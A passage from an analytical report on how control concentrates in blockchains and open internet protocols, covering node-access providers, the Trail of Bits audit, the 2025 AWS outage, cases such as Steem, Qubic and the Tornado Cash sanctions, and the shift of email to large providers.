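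A few days later OpenSea removed the NFT without explanation. It also disappeared from every wallet on Marlinspike's device, although the ledger still recorded it as his. He looked at the requests MetaMask sent and found that the wallet got his balance from Infura, his recent transactions from the lookup site Etherscan, and his list of NFTs from OpenSea. Once OpenSea stopped listing the NFT, the wallet could no longer display it.

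Marlinspike attributes this to the difference between servers and clients. A blockchain is a network of servers that store the ledger and stay online to communicate with one another. Phones and browsers are clients, which can't do that work and have to rely on a server. But "people do not want to run their own servers", so companies run them instead.

Marlinspike thinks web3 platforms become hard to replace, even though the records are public and users of a bad service can in principle move to another. For example, the NFT standard had no rule for paying royalties to artists, and it was too late to add one, so OpenSea created its own system. A competitor could copy everything on the ledger but would still lack OpenSea's royalty settings.

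His experiment involved one NFT and a few wallets, but anyone could confirm the explanation by watching a wallet's traffic. OpenSea removed the NFT from other companies' products, probably without meaning to, just by changing its own listings.

### Buterin's reply and the arrival of light clients

Buterin called Marlinspike's account a correct criticism of the ecosystem's current state but said it missed where blockchains were going, CoinDesk (2022) reported. In a message that Battelle Media (2022) reproduces, he blamed a "missing middle" between options that were centralized but easy and options that were decentralized but hard. He said new cryptography was about to offer the best of both. According to ForkLog, he also objected to the comparison with servers because a node doesn't have to run continuously, and he expected nodes to become easier and cheaper to run. He therefore saw central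 services as early shortcuts that developers could later replace.

The most important replacement is the light client, a program that checks a server's answers without storing the ledger. Every Ethereum block has a short header containing a "root hash", a fingerprint of all accounts. In the simplest version, software hashes the accounts in pairs, then hashes pairs of the results until one hash remains. To prove Ana's balance, a server sends her phone the balance and the neighboring hash at each level. The phone recomputes the root and compares it with the header. A false balance would produce the wrong root. With a billion accounts, the proof needs only about 30 hashes. The phone can also check the header, because a randomly chosen committee of 512 validators signs it.

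This answers much of Marlinspike's complaint about unverified data, and hardware is no longer an obstacle. Costa Hackspacher, Trautwein and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Ethereum Energy Consumption via Network Mapping*, ran Helios, a light client, for six hours on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, a computer that costs about $15.

But a light client can't make a server answer. It also can't tell whether a list of an address's past transactions or NFTs is complete, because the header contains no index of them. A light client would have detected a false balance, but Marlinspike's wallet would not have kept displaying his NFT unless he had told it which token to look for.

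Light clients have not yet replaced the shortcuts. MetaMask still sent most requests through Infura by default in October 2025, almost four years after Buterin's reply. Light-client users are hard to count because a client that gets its data from an ordinary server doesn't show up on the network. The default setting is better evidence of what most people use, since most wallet users never change it, according to Wang and Van Cutsem. People who use an application through its website often can't change the provider.

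Wang and Van Cutsem also measured how applications connect, using an existing dataset of web traffic from 1,572 blockchain applications. They examined the 383 whose websites contacted node-access companies directly. Of these, 47.5 percent used Infura, 31 percent Alchemy and 12 percent Binance, and some used more than one. This is less concentrated than Marlinspike described, but the count weights small and popular applications equally and omits requests made through users' wallets, where Infura is often the default.

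The delay is partly financial. Ethereum pays validators to confirm blocks, but it doesn't pay nodes to answer requests, and light clients would send more of them. Wang and Van Cutsem have built a working prototype of PARP, a system in which a phone makes a tiny payment with each request and a node puts down a deposit that it loses if the phone proves an answer false. In *Make Ethereum Cypherpunk Again*, Buterin (2023) mainly blames transaction fees for Ethereum's drift from its original aims. When fees exceeded $100, he writes, only gamblers were still willing to pay. Marlinspike had similarly argued that people who trade NFTs for profit don't care how the system distributes trust. If both are right, better tools will not be enough, because most users don't strongly want them.

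### The Trail of Bits audit and newer counts

The most ambitious inspection of the blockchains themselves is *Are Blockchains Decentralized?* by Sultanik, Remie and colleagues (June 2022). DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid the security company Trail of Bits to find out how decentralized blockchains were. The report found that four mining pools could together take over Bitcoin, and it also examined the software and cables that the pools and nodes relied on.

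Some of the problems inspectors found came from carelessness. Mining pools sent instructions to their miners without encryption. One large pool appeared to give every account the password "123", and another told its miners to ignore the password field.

Other weaknesses came from how messages travel. Three internet providers carried 60 percent of Bitcoin's traffic, a figure the audit took from a 2017 study, and the traffic was unencrypted, so a provider could read messages and drop the ones it chose. Delays matter because miners who haven't heard about the latest block waste their work. If blocks arrive at a rate λ and messages take a time Δ to spread, the share β of computing power that an attacker needs satisfies

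β = (1 − β) / (1 + (1 − β)λΔ).

Without delay, β is 50 percent. With Bitcoin's ten-minute blocks, a delay of about 8 minutes lowers β to 40 percent, and 38 minutes lowers it to 20 percent. The actual delays in early 2021 lowered it only to about 49 percent. An attacker would have to slow most of the world's miners for a long time, and the large pools would notice and could connect to each other directly. Bitcoin's main software, Bitcoin Core, has encrypted traffic between nodes by default since 2024, which makes it harder to pick out particular messages. A provider can still cut the connection, though.

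Four people had permission to change Bitcoin Core's code, and Sultanik and colleagues treat them as a central point of trust. But these developers can't install a new version on anyone else's computer. In June 2021, 21 percent of Bitcoin nodes were running an old version with known flaws. This was bad for security, but it also shows that many operators don't accept changes promptly, or at all. That August, Ethereum's ledger split for a time because three mining pools hadn't installed an urgent fix.

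The audit identifies parties that could interfere with blockchains, but it has few examples of anyone doing so. It therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that of DSHR's Blog (2022), which took it as confirmation that large blockchains had been centralized all along. In one example, an unknown party flooded Bitcoin with fake nodes in 2021, for no clear purpose. In another, a party ran up to 40 percent of the exit points of Tor, the anonymity network, and altered Bitcoin traffic there. Neither party was a mining pool or an established internet provider. The audit's clearest case of insiders using their position is the 2016 change to Ethereum's software that reversed a theft.

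In newer data on hosting, the results depend on whether researchers count computers or validators. Costa Hackspacher and colleagues contacted 6,934 Ethereum nodes in June 2026. The German company Hetzner hosted 17 percent of them and Amazon 12 percent, while about half matched none of the 14 cloud companies on the researchers' list. Some of that half may use smaller clouds, but the method also misses nodes that don't accept incoming connections, many of which are probably in people's homes.

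*Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators* (2024) found a similar balance among the computers it located, with about half on home connections. But about 90 percent of the validators it located were in clouds, because one professional machine can run hundreds of validators, while a home machine usually runs a few. The validator figure is more relevant to whether a cloud company could stall Ethereum, although it is older and doesn't cover every validator.

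Ethereum also has a wider choice of software than Bitcoin. An Ethereum node runs two programs, and Costa Hackspacher and colleagues' classification includes seven options for each. Most users can still end up on the same one, as they did when Prysm's share was more than 70 percent. Separately written programs can also share a flaw if they use the same code libraries. Sultanik and colleagues compared the libraries behind Bitcoin Core and Geth, a leading Ethereum program, and scored their similarity at 0.90, where 1 means identical.

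### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centers in Northern Virginia revealed some of these dependencies at once. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* traces the fault to software that updates the internet addresses of a database service. One copy of the software had fallen behind and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address. Amazon services that needed the database failed too.

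The times below come from AWS, Infura's incident report (2025), Coinbase's *Site Performance* (2025) and Pingoru's *Base incident* (2025). Base is a network that Coinbase launched to process transactions more cheaply and then record them on Ethereum.

| Service | Effect | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Faults in Northern Virginia | 06:48 to 21:20 |
| Infura | Outages in access to Ethereum and six other networks | 07:16 to 10:22, then 15:40 to 22:26 |
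| Coinbase | Customers possibly unable to log in, buy or sell | 07:33 until login returned at 11:06 |
| Base | Reduced capacity, including block production | 08:23 to 09:50 |

Some MetaMask users saw a balance of zero. Their money was safe, as CryptoSlate's *Why did MetaMask show $0 on Ethereum when AWS went offline?* explains, but the wallet couldn't get the true figure from Infura. Infura could redirect requests to partner companies, but only for customers on its higher-priced plans who had turned this option on.

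Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana kept adding blocks throughout the AWS outage. Cryptonewz (2025) credits their widely spread validators and independent operators. That explanation may be right, but the outage was a weak test of it because, according to AWS, servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers mainly had trouble starting new ones and using related services. A validator on a rented Amazon server in Virginia could probably have kept running as usual. If Amazon's servers had shut down, Ethereum could have kept finalizing blocks only if the validators on them held less than a third of the stake, which node counts can't establish.

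Base's design is more fragile, because only one machine at a time, the sequencer, orders its transactions. Two months earlier, Base had stopped for 33 minutes without any fault at Amazon, because the sequencer slowed down and the switch to a replacement failed (The Block, *Base network says sequencer handoff failure caused 33-minute mainnet outage*, 2025).

After the October outage, Coinbase said it would review how it used Amazon's data centers. On 7 May 2026, overheating at one of them stopped trading on Coinbase again, for almost seven hours according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Resumes Trading After Seven-Hour Exchange Outage* (2026). Gergely Orosz's *Reliability fail* quotes the company's explanation. Five machines matched buyers with sellers, and trading could continue with any three, but all five were in the same building and three failed. Coinbase had put them together because messages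 between buildings would have slowed trading. Solana's validators have gathered in Frankfurt for much the same reason.

These outages were accidents, so they show how much people depend on a company but not what it would do with its power. A government order to block one address could cut that user off from Infura as completely as the outage did. The user would have a stronger reason to change providers, because an order might last for years, while the outage lasted about a day. False answers to a few chosen users could do more harm than an outage or a block, because those users might never learn that they needed to switch.

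## Shocks that tested whether concentrated operators had real control

Deliberate attempts to use a concentrated position are better evidence about control than accidental outages, because someone wanted a particular result and others could resist. Seven episodes between 2014 and 2025 come close to testing control in this way. In some, a few operators had enough power to override everyone else. In others, a government or a rival project pressured the system from outside.

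### Near-majorities of computing power

In June 2014, the mining pool GHash.io produced more than half of Bitcoin's blocks for one day, according to *The Miner's Dilemma* (2014). A lasting majority would have let its operator censor payments. But miners moved to other pools, and the operator cut its share and publicly promised to stay away from 50 percent.

The operator's share may have fallen because miners were free to leave, which is a common explanation, or because the operator chose to retreat. The operator had reason to do so, since it earned its income in bitcoin and fear of an attack could have lowered the price. Both explanations predict a falling share, so the episode can't separate them. The episode is also weak evidence about an operator that wants to attack, because such an operator could act before the miners noticed.

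Whenever Bitcoin mining became less concentrated, it soon concentrated again. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti et al., 2019) found that the inequality of pools' shares peaked in June 2014, April 2016 and January 2018. The leading pools kept changing, and three of the largest in 2018 had not existed in early 2016. But *Measurement and Analysis of the Bitcoin Networks* (2019) found that the top five together produced more than 51 percent of blocks every day from February 2016 to January 2019. In the first half of 2018, three pools had a majority, and the hardware maker Bitmain owned two of them. Miners could easily leave a pool, but most who left joined another large one.

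China had much more power over Bitcoin than GHash.io did. Pools run from China grew from 42 to 77 percent of the network's computing power between January 2015 and January 2018, according to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018), though some of their miners were abroad. In May 2021, the Chinese government announced a ban on mining. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) reports that the official motive was to reduce coal use, and that the government was tightening control over electronic payments at the same time.

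When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, its measured share of computing power fell from 44 percent in April to zero for two months that summer, and the network lost about 51 percent of its power, according to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025). Once mining difficulty adjusted, each remaining machine earned about twice as much bitcoin. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) argues that computing power should therefore recover from any ban that doesn't permanently lower bitcoin's price, although new machines may take time to arrive. Many of the machines in China went to Kazakhstan by truck, and others went to the United States. By the end of 2021, the network had regained its earlier power.

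China's measured share of mining was back up to 22 percent by September. That was too soon for many machines to have returned from abroad, so some miners had probably stayed and restarted in secret.

China's mining ban is strong evidence that Bitcoin can survive the sudden loss of half its machines, but much weaker evidence that it can resist capture, because the government drove miners out and didn't try to use them. It could have ordered pool operators to block certain payments, and nobody knows how many miners would have left those pools in response. The ban also did more to change where the machines were than who controlled the pools. AntPool and F2Pool, both founded in China, are still among the three largest.

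Qubic, a small blockchain project, tried to use computing power to gain control of Monero, a proof-of-work currency that hides who pays whom. Qubic recruited miners with bonuses, sold the monero they mined, and used part of the proceeds to buy back its own token. In August 2025, it announced a "51% takeover".

*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) tested that claim. Monero's blocks don't identify who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined data from Monero nodes, Qubic's instructions to its miners, and keys that Qubic later published. Qubic's share of blocks averaged 23.4 percent. It passed 50 percent in some individual hours but never over a whole day.

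Qubic also used a tactic called selfish mining, in which a miner keeps new blocks secret and releases them later. If the secret chain is longer than the public one, the network switches to it and other miners' recent blocks drop out. If the two are equally long, other miners choose which to extend. Suppose they never choose the attacker's. An attacker with a share α of the computing power then ends up with this fraction of the ledger's blocks:

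R = (4α²(1 − α)² − α³) / (1 − α − 2α² + α³).

When other miners never choose its chain in a tie, a miner that withholds blocks gets a larger share of the ledger than its share of computing power only if it has more than one third of that power. Lee and Kim found that other miners almost never chose Qubic's chain in a tie. In the ten periods when Qubic was most clearly withholding blocks, it averaged about 28.3 percent of computing power. The formula for withholding gives a miner of that size 24.6 percent of the ledger, and Qubic got 25.8 percent. Withholding also slows the ledger, which makes mining easier for a while afterward. Even with that benefit, Qubic got 11,045 blocks, 4 percent fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

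The campaign did disrupt Monero. More blocks than usual dropped out of the ledger, sometimes several in a row, so recipients had to wait longer before they could trust a payment. Monero users connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed some of its secret blocks and tried to publish them early. Qubic responded by encrypting messages and leaving transactions out of the block data it shared. Lee and Kim can't establish whether the users' efforts made a difference. Qubic had too little computing power, and in at least eleven cases it wasted work on blocks that competed with each other, which may be enough to explain its failure.

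Qubic may have cared more about publicity than mining income. If so, prices show little benefit. Between 1 August and 17 October, Qubic's token fell 43 percent, while Monero's currency fell 1 percent.

### Attempts to change the rules

Computing power doesn't give miners control of a blockchain's rules, because each node rejects blocks that break the rules in its own software. Bitcoin's users relied on this in 2017, during a dispute about how many payments should fit in a block. That May, developers and miners made the New York Agreement, as *An Overview of Forks and Coordination in Blockchain Development* (2021) recounts. Under their plan, SegWit2x, miners would first activate SegWit, an upgrade that made better use of each block, and the network would then raise the block size limit from 1 to 2 megabytes by November. Miners with most of Bitcoin's computing power supported the plan.

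SegWit succeeded after some users announced that, from 1 August 2017, their nodes would discard blocks from any miner who did not signal support for it. According to *An Empirical Study on Governance in Bitcoin's Consensus Evolution* (2023), miners' signals reached the required 80 percent on 20 July. But the larger block size limit required everyone else to install new software. Many users and developers refused, and the organizers called it off in November.

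Opponents of the plan remember the episode as a victory of users over miners. The evidence is mixed, because miners may have activated SegWit to get the larger blocks they had been promised, not because of the users' deadline, and some of the strongest supporters of large blocks had already left in August to start a separate currency, Bitcoin Cash. Still, the plan collapsed about two months before pool concentration peaked in January 2018, so a few pools could dominate mining without being able to choose the rules.

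Ethereum's developers had more success with a rule change in 2016. The DAO, an investment fund controlled by token votes, had raised $150 million from more than 11,000 people, according to *From Technology to Society* (2020). It held about 15 percent of all ether. In June, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about 30 percent of the fund's holdings, or 4.5 percent of all ether, as *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) recounts. The fund's rules delayed the attacker's withdrawal for several weeks, which gave the developers time to act.

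They considered a smaller change that would only freeze the ether, but it had technical and legal problems. Instead, they released software that moved the money to a program from which investors could reclaim it. *Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) reports that 85 percent of the vote favored the plan, and *From Technology to Society* reports that miners with over 90 percent of mining power signaled support. The change took effect on 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000. Those who objected kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, which still exists but has always been much smaller.

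*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes the reversal as an emergency intervention by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then approved by adopting it. The developers could not force anyone to install the software, but they wrote it, set the timetable and kept the Ethereum name. Many users also wanted their money back. The reversal therefore shows that a small group could rewrite the ledger with broad consent, but it does not show that the group could have done so against strong opposition.

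On Steem, a blockchain for social media posts, a new owner took control without that consent. Steem's token holders elected 20 leading "witnesses" to write blocks and approve changes to the rules. Each account could vote for up to 30 candidates and put the full weight of its tokens behind each one, so the largest bloc of voters could fill every seat. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) had already warned that a few large shareholders might control the seats, and *Comparison of Decentralization in DPoS and PoW Blockchains* (2020) had traced most blocks to the votes of a few voters.

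In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of the blockchain TRON, bought the company behind Steem, another blockchain. The purchase gave him 30 percent of Steem's tokens, according to *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024). Steem's elected witnesses changed the software to freeze his tokens. In March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex voted with their customers' tokens for Sun's candidates, who replaced the witnesses and lifted the freeze. Sun had invested in Poloniex. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes and said they had not understood the dispute.

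Sun's opponents then copied the ledger, left out his tokens, and launched the copy as Hive on 20 March. Users kept their posts and balances on Hive. But in May, Steem's new witnesses confiscated the tokens that dozens of opponents still held there.

Sun's defenders could fairly object that control was concentrated before he arrived, since about 20 people had frozen a buyer's property without asking other token holders. The takeover replaced one small group with another, and the exchanges made it possible by voting with coins they didn't own.

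### The Tornado Cash sanctions

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on Ethereum and some other blockchains that hides where money came from. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 1 ether, and later withdraw it to a new address by proving that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. Nobody can change its main programs or switch them off. On 8 August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, banned Americans from using it and alleged that it had been used to launder more than $7 billion since 2019.

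Ethereum's change to proof of stake came five weeks later and introduced a new system of builders and relays. Because that system began after the sanctions, researchers can't compare how its relays behaved before and after them. Flashbots developed the new auction software and also ran the most popular relay, which refused blocks containing sanctioned transactions. By 21 November 2022, relays with such filters supplied 79 percent of all new blocks, according to *Merge Anniversary*, a review by Fred and sui414 published by Flashbots. Their share fell to 17 percent in April 2023 and was nearing 30 percent that September. Protos' *High number of Ethereum blocks censoring US sanctioned users*, from about January 2024, reported a share of nearly 50 percent for one week.

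Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If a share p of blocks leaves out a payment and the rest would include it, the payment waits 12/(1 − p) seconds on average.

| Date | Blocks from filtering relays (percent) | Average wait for a sanctioned payment (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2022 | 79 | 57 |
| April 2023 | 17 | 14 |
| September 2023 | almost 30 | 17 |
| About January 2024 | almost 50 | 24 |

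Even at the peak, the chance of waiting more than ten minutes would have been below 1 in 100,000. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that measured delays of seconds. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) concludes that the sanctions delayed these transactions but did not exclude them, because some relays didn't filter.

These sources report no payment that the network permanently excluded. In Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*, Ansgar Dietrichs of the Ethereum Foundation argued that the network as a whole doesn't censor as long as some validators don't filter. That is correct if the other validators accept the blocks that non-filtering validators produce. Permanent exclusion would require a large majority to reject any block containing a sanctioned payment, and no one attempted this.

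The filters also had gaps. Three of the four relays that claimed to comply in 2022 still passed some sanctioned transactions. When OFAC added more addresses on 8 November, Flashbots took two days to update its list, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023). *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* found that a transaction from one newly sanctioned address still passed through the Flashbots relay three weeks later.

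Fred and sui414 credit the fall in filtering to deliberate effort. Flashbots published its relay's code, two relays without filters announced their launch on 30 November 2022, and Flashbots' own builders sent them blocks. Validators also gained a setting that let them build their own block when bids were low. Flashbots had an interest in this account, since its relay had caused much of the problem. Another Flashbots article, *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, suggests a more commercial reason. Ultra Sound, which became the leading relay, was generally considered the fastest and didn't lose valuable blocks by filtering, so even validators who cared only about money had good reason to use it.

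The dispersal among relays hid Tornado Cash users' growing dependence on one builder. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth and colleagues tracked 12 large builders. The share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023. But on 17 August 2023, a court ruled that the sanctions could cover Tornado Cash's programs. By the end of the month, builders that made 89 percent of blocks had stopped including its transactions. After that, Titan handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that the 12 builders processed, though it had built only 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since February.

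If only Titan had included sanctioned payments, their average wait would have been about two minutes. If Titan had also stopped, users would have depended on much smaller builders and on validators who built their own blocks. Sanctioned payments were still getting through, but a policy change by one company could have made them much slower.

Brownworth and colleagues found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in priority fees than other blocks, and they conclude that those who accepted the transactions did so on principle. But builders include such transactions by default unless they filter them out, so indifference could explain some of this behavior. Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, suggest instead that sanctioned users may have paid more to have their transactions included, because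 those transactions had higher gas limits. But a gas limit is the amount of computation a transaction may use, not the price offered for it. Mixing coins needs much more computation than a simple payment, so the higher limits may not mean that users offered more.

### Why users left and did not return

The sanctions on Tornado Cash had their greatest effect on users. Brownworth and colleagues found that the average number of weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 to 307, and that deposits and withdrawals together fell by 72 percent. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) add in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* that major wallets disabled the service or displayed warnings, and that node-access companies refused to pass on its transactions. Use also collapsed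 on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to American companies but share many of the same wallets.

An expert could get around most of those obstacles by running a node and contacting the programs directly, and a payment sent that way would usually have reached the ledger within a minute. Few people took the trouble or accepted the legal risk. Brownworth and colleagues observe that compliance was strongest among users, weaker among builders, and weaker still among validators. The companies closest to users therefore had more influence than the operators counted in most measurements of decentralization.

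An American appeals court overturned the sanctions on Tornado Cash in November 2024, and the Treasury removed the mixer from its list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues followed its use for three more months and found no clear rebound. They attribute this to lost trust and to a shrinking crowd of users, since a mixer gives less privacy when fewer people use it. Legal danger also remained, as a Dutch court had sent one developer to prison in 2024 and another was still awaiting trial in New York. Three months may also have been too short for new users to arrive.

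The two studies disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that by late 2023 most pools had recovered to around their earlier levels or above. Cristodaro and colleagues report that the Ethereum pools, which had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months and kept falling. But their counts of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025. Either the fall was smaller than they report, or much of the money had come back. In both accounts, many owners left their coins in place while few new people joined.

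Relays that had introduced filters because of the sanctions kept filtering after the delisting, partly because OFAC's list still included other Ethereum addresses. In August 2026, MEV Watch, a site that campaigns against filtering, attributed 38.7 percent of relay deliveries to relays with filters. This figure can't extend the table above, because several relays can deliver the same block. One filtering relay delivered 3,641 of the 6,485 blocks that builders supplied on one day, so more than half passed through at least one filter, though many of them probably came through a neutral relay as well.

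### Comparing the seven cases

Cheap exit, visible abuse and an organized community are the usual explanations for why some systems recover.

| Case | Could people leave cheaply? | Was the threat visible? | Did opponents organize? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHash.io, 2014 | Yes, by switching pools | Yes | Loosely | Its share fell |
| The DAO, 2016 | Partly, by keeping the old ledger | Yes | A minority did | The reversal succeeded |
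| SegWit2x, 2017 | Yes, by keeping the old software | Yes | Yes | Organizers dropped the larger blocks |
| Steem, 2020 | Partly, by copying the ledger | Yes | Yes | Sun won, and opponents left for Hive |
| China's ban, 2021 | No, miners had to ship machines | Yes | No | Mining recovered, largely abroad |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | Yes for validators, harder for ordinary users | Yes | Yes | Payments got through, but most users left |
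| Qubic, 2025 | Yes, miners could leave Qubic | Mostly | Yes | Disruption without lasting control |

People could see the threat in nearly every case, so visibility doesn't explain why some networks recovered and others were captured. Whether people organized doesn't explain much more. Steem's users organized quickly and still lost the original network, while Bitcoin recovered from China's ban because thousands of miners separately pursued higher earnings. How easily people could leave explains more of the cases, but Bitcoin mining recovered even though moving machines out of China was expensive.

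The outcome may instead depend on whose cooperation the powerful party still needs. GHash.io needed its miners' machines, and the supporters of SegWit2x needed users to install new software. Ethereum's developers needed the same in 2016 and got it. On Steem, by contrast, Sun needed only enough votes under the existing rules, and three exchanges could supply them. Relays could not exclude Tornado Cash unless nearly every other block producer joined them, but a website host could take a site offline on its own. This explanation fits all seven cases, but it was drawn from them, so testing it would require new ones.

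Seven cases are also too few to separate several causes, especially when some answers in the table are debatable. The DAO reversal could count as a capture because a small group changed the ledger, or as ordinary collective choice if most participants agreed to it. Few of the cases involved a determined attempt to take over a network. GHash.io's operator gave no sign of wanting to, and China wanted miners to leave. Sun and Qubic came closest, and one of the two succeeded.

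The selection is also biased. All seven cases became famous because many people noticed and argued about them, so we should expect visibility and organized opposition to appear often. A pool that quietly delayed a few payments, or a node-access company that lied to a few users, might never have entered the record.

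## Histories of email, chat, the web and federated social networks

Email has used the same open standard since 1982, and in that time a network of cooperating volunteers has become an industry. Discussion groups, chat and the web also began with designs that let anyone run a server, and newer social networks have copied the idea. These protocols have no mining rewards or votes for sale, so their histories can show whether control concentrates even without money built into the system.

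### Email from open relays to reputation

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). According to *Not that Simple* (Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, 2022), SMTP's designers wanted reliable and efficient delivery and gave little thought to security. Until the late 1990s, many servers were "open relays" by default and passed on mail from anyone to anyone. Administrators did this as a favor to one another because connections were slow and often failed.

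Relaying other people's email became expensive in the 1990s. A spammer could send a company's server one message with thousands of recipients, and the company paid to deliver every copy. *The Death of Decentralized Email*, an essay by a Bitcoin engineer who once worked for an email marketing company, describes the response. Administrators closed their own relays, then refused mail from relays that others had left open, and then shared lists of offenders. Some list operators blocked whole ranges of addresses to stop one spammer, which also blocked other senders in those ranges. When malware began sending spam from home computers, many internet providers blocked port 25, which servers use to deliver mail. According to the essay, spam reached 89 percent of all email in 2010 and still makes up more than half.

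Spam filters first judged a message by its words and later by its sender's reputation. Reputation works better for large receivers, since a company with a hundred million mailboxes gets mail from many more senders than one with a hundred. The number of standards documents related to email also grew, from fewer than 100 in about 2001 to 481 in September 2021, according to Holzbauer and colleagues.

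As spam made mail servers harder to run, large companies offered easier alternatives. Hotmail offered free mail in a web browser from 1996, and Microsoft bought it the next year. Gmail arrived in 2004 with hundreds of times as much storage as Hotmail then offered. Google and Microsoft later sold mail to organizations in a bundle with calendars and documents, so a business that wanted the documents got mail at almost no extra cost. APNIC's *Who reads your email?* (2023) attributes the move to large providers to the difficulty of fighting spam and handling growing traffic. Bundling encouraged the same move at the same time, so the providers' growth doesn't show whether bundling or those difficulties mattered more.

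Hashcash, an early form of proof of work that Adam Back published in 1997, might have preserved small servers. It requires the sender's computer to solve a small puzzle for each recipient. If a puzzle takes one second, a processor can send at most 86,400 messages a day, which is plenty for a person but very few for a spammer. *The Death of Decentralized Email* attributes its failure to timing, because a server that required the puzzle would have rejected nearly all legitimate mail until everyone else had adopted it too. An administrator could install a filter or a blocklist alone and benefit the same day. Hashcash was also weak against spammers who hijack other people's computers, because those computers do the computation.

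### Why large providers reject mail from a new server

Suppose Mira runs a small translation business and wants to handle its email herself. She installs free server software on a computer at home and writes to a customer who uses Gmail.

The message probably never gets through. Even if Mira's internet provider doesn't block port 25, the receiving server may find her IP address on Spamhaus' *Policy Blocklist (PBL)*, which lists home and office connections that should never deliver mail directly. Her address can be listed regardless of anything she has done. Internet providers help compile the list, and most IP addresses are on it, according to Spamhaus.

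So Mira rents a server in a data center. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require the server's numerical address to point to a name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, and that name to point back to the same address. The hosting company usually controls the record that links the address to the name, so she has to set it through them. If the two records don't match, Gmail slows her mail and returns error 4.7.23, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

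Like every sender to Gmail, Mira must also prove that her mail comes from her domain, either by publishing a list of the servers allowed to send for it (SPF) or by signing each message with a secret key (DKIM). Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts must do both and publish a policy for mail that fails the checks (DMARC). Mira's server must also encrypt its connection to Gmail.

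None of this shows Gmail whether Mira is a spammer. Her domain has no history, and her rented address may have a bad one from a previous customer. If she shares the address, the other senders' behavior counts against her too. Google tells senders to increase their volume slowly and to keep spam reports below 0.3 percent, preferably below 0.1 percent. For someone who sends 200 messages a day, one complaint is 0.5 percent. She may not be able to see her rate. Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* warns that a sender may need more volume before the company's dashboard shows any data or before Google can analyze a request for help. Google also refuses requests from email providers to exempt their mail from filtering.

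Each check has a sensible purpose, and a spammer would fail most of them, but together they favor senders who are already large. Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) points out that a small server cut off by a large provider loses many of its correspondents and has little recourse, while the provider is barely affected.

Some operators meet every published requirement and still fail to get their mail delivered. Fenollosa (2022), in *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years*, describes giving up a server he had run since 1999. He had set up all the authentication, and he says his IP address had sent no spam in the ten years he had been its only user. He blames blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, and says that large providers silently delete some messages after accepting them. Silent deletion is hard to check from outside, and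 Google says it returns a code and a reason whenever it rejects a message. Other people with small servers report no trouble after careful configuration. A measured failure rate for small servers would be better evidence than these accounts.

Fenollosa proposes bans that start at ten minutes and lengthen with each offense, an end to blocking whole ranges of IP addresses, a daily notice of deleted mail, and an appeal process that he would gladly pay for. The large providers could probably afford all of this, but they have little reason to do it because a customer who never receives a message usually blames the sender.

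### Google's and Microsoft's shares of mail

A domain's "MX record" in the DNS names the server for its incoming mail, so researchers can count how many domains each company handles mail for. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed 93,538 popular domains for four years. The newest figures are in Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, and come from a daily count of about 659,000 domains that he runs at a marketing company.

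| Source and date | Google (percent) | Microsoft (percent) | Own server (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2017 | 26.2 | 7.9 | 11.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, June 2021 | 28.5 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| Berezin, 2016 | – | – | 44.6 |
| Berezin, 18 July 2026 | 21.8 | 16.8 | 22.4 |

The two series use different methods, so they don't form one trend. Liu and colleagues kept only domains that stayed popular throughout, and identified mail providers by combining the MX record with the server's greeting and security certificate. Berezin uses only the server's name, so he counts mail.example.com as example.com's own server even if another company runs it. When Liu and colleagues tested a names-only method on random .com domains with unusual records, it was right only 40 percent of the time, so Berezin's figures for self-hosting are probably too high. His list of domains also changed in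 2022, which may account for part of the fall since 2016. But self-hosting declined in both series, and it fell by a third in Liu and colleagues' more careful series.

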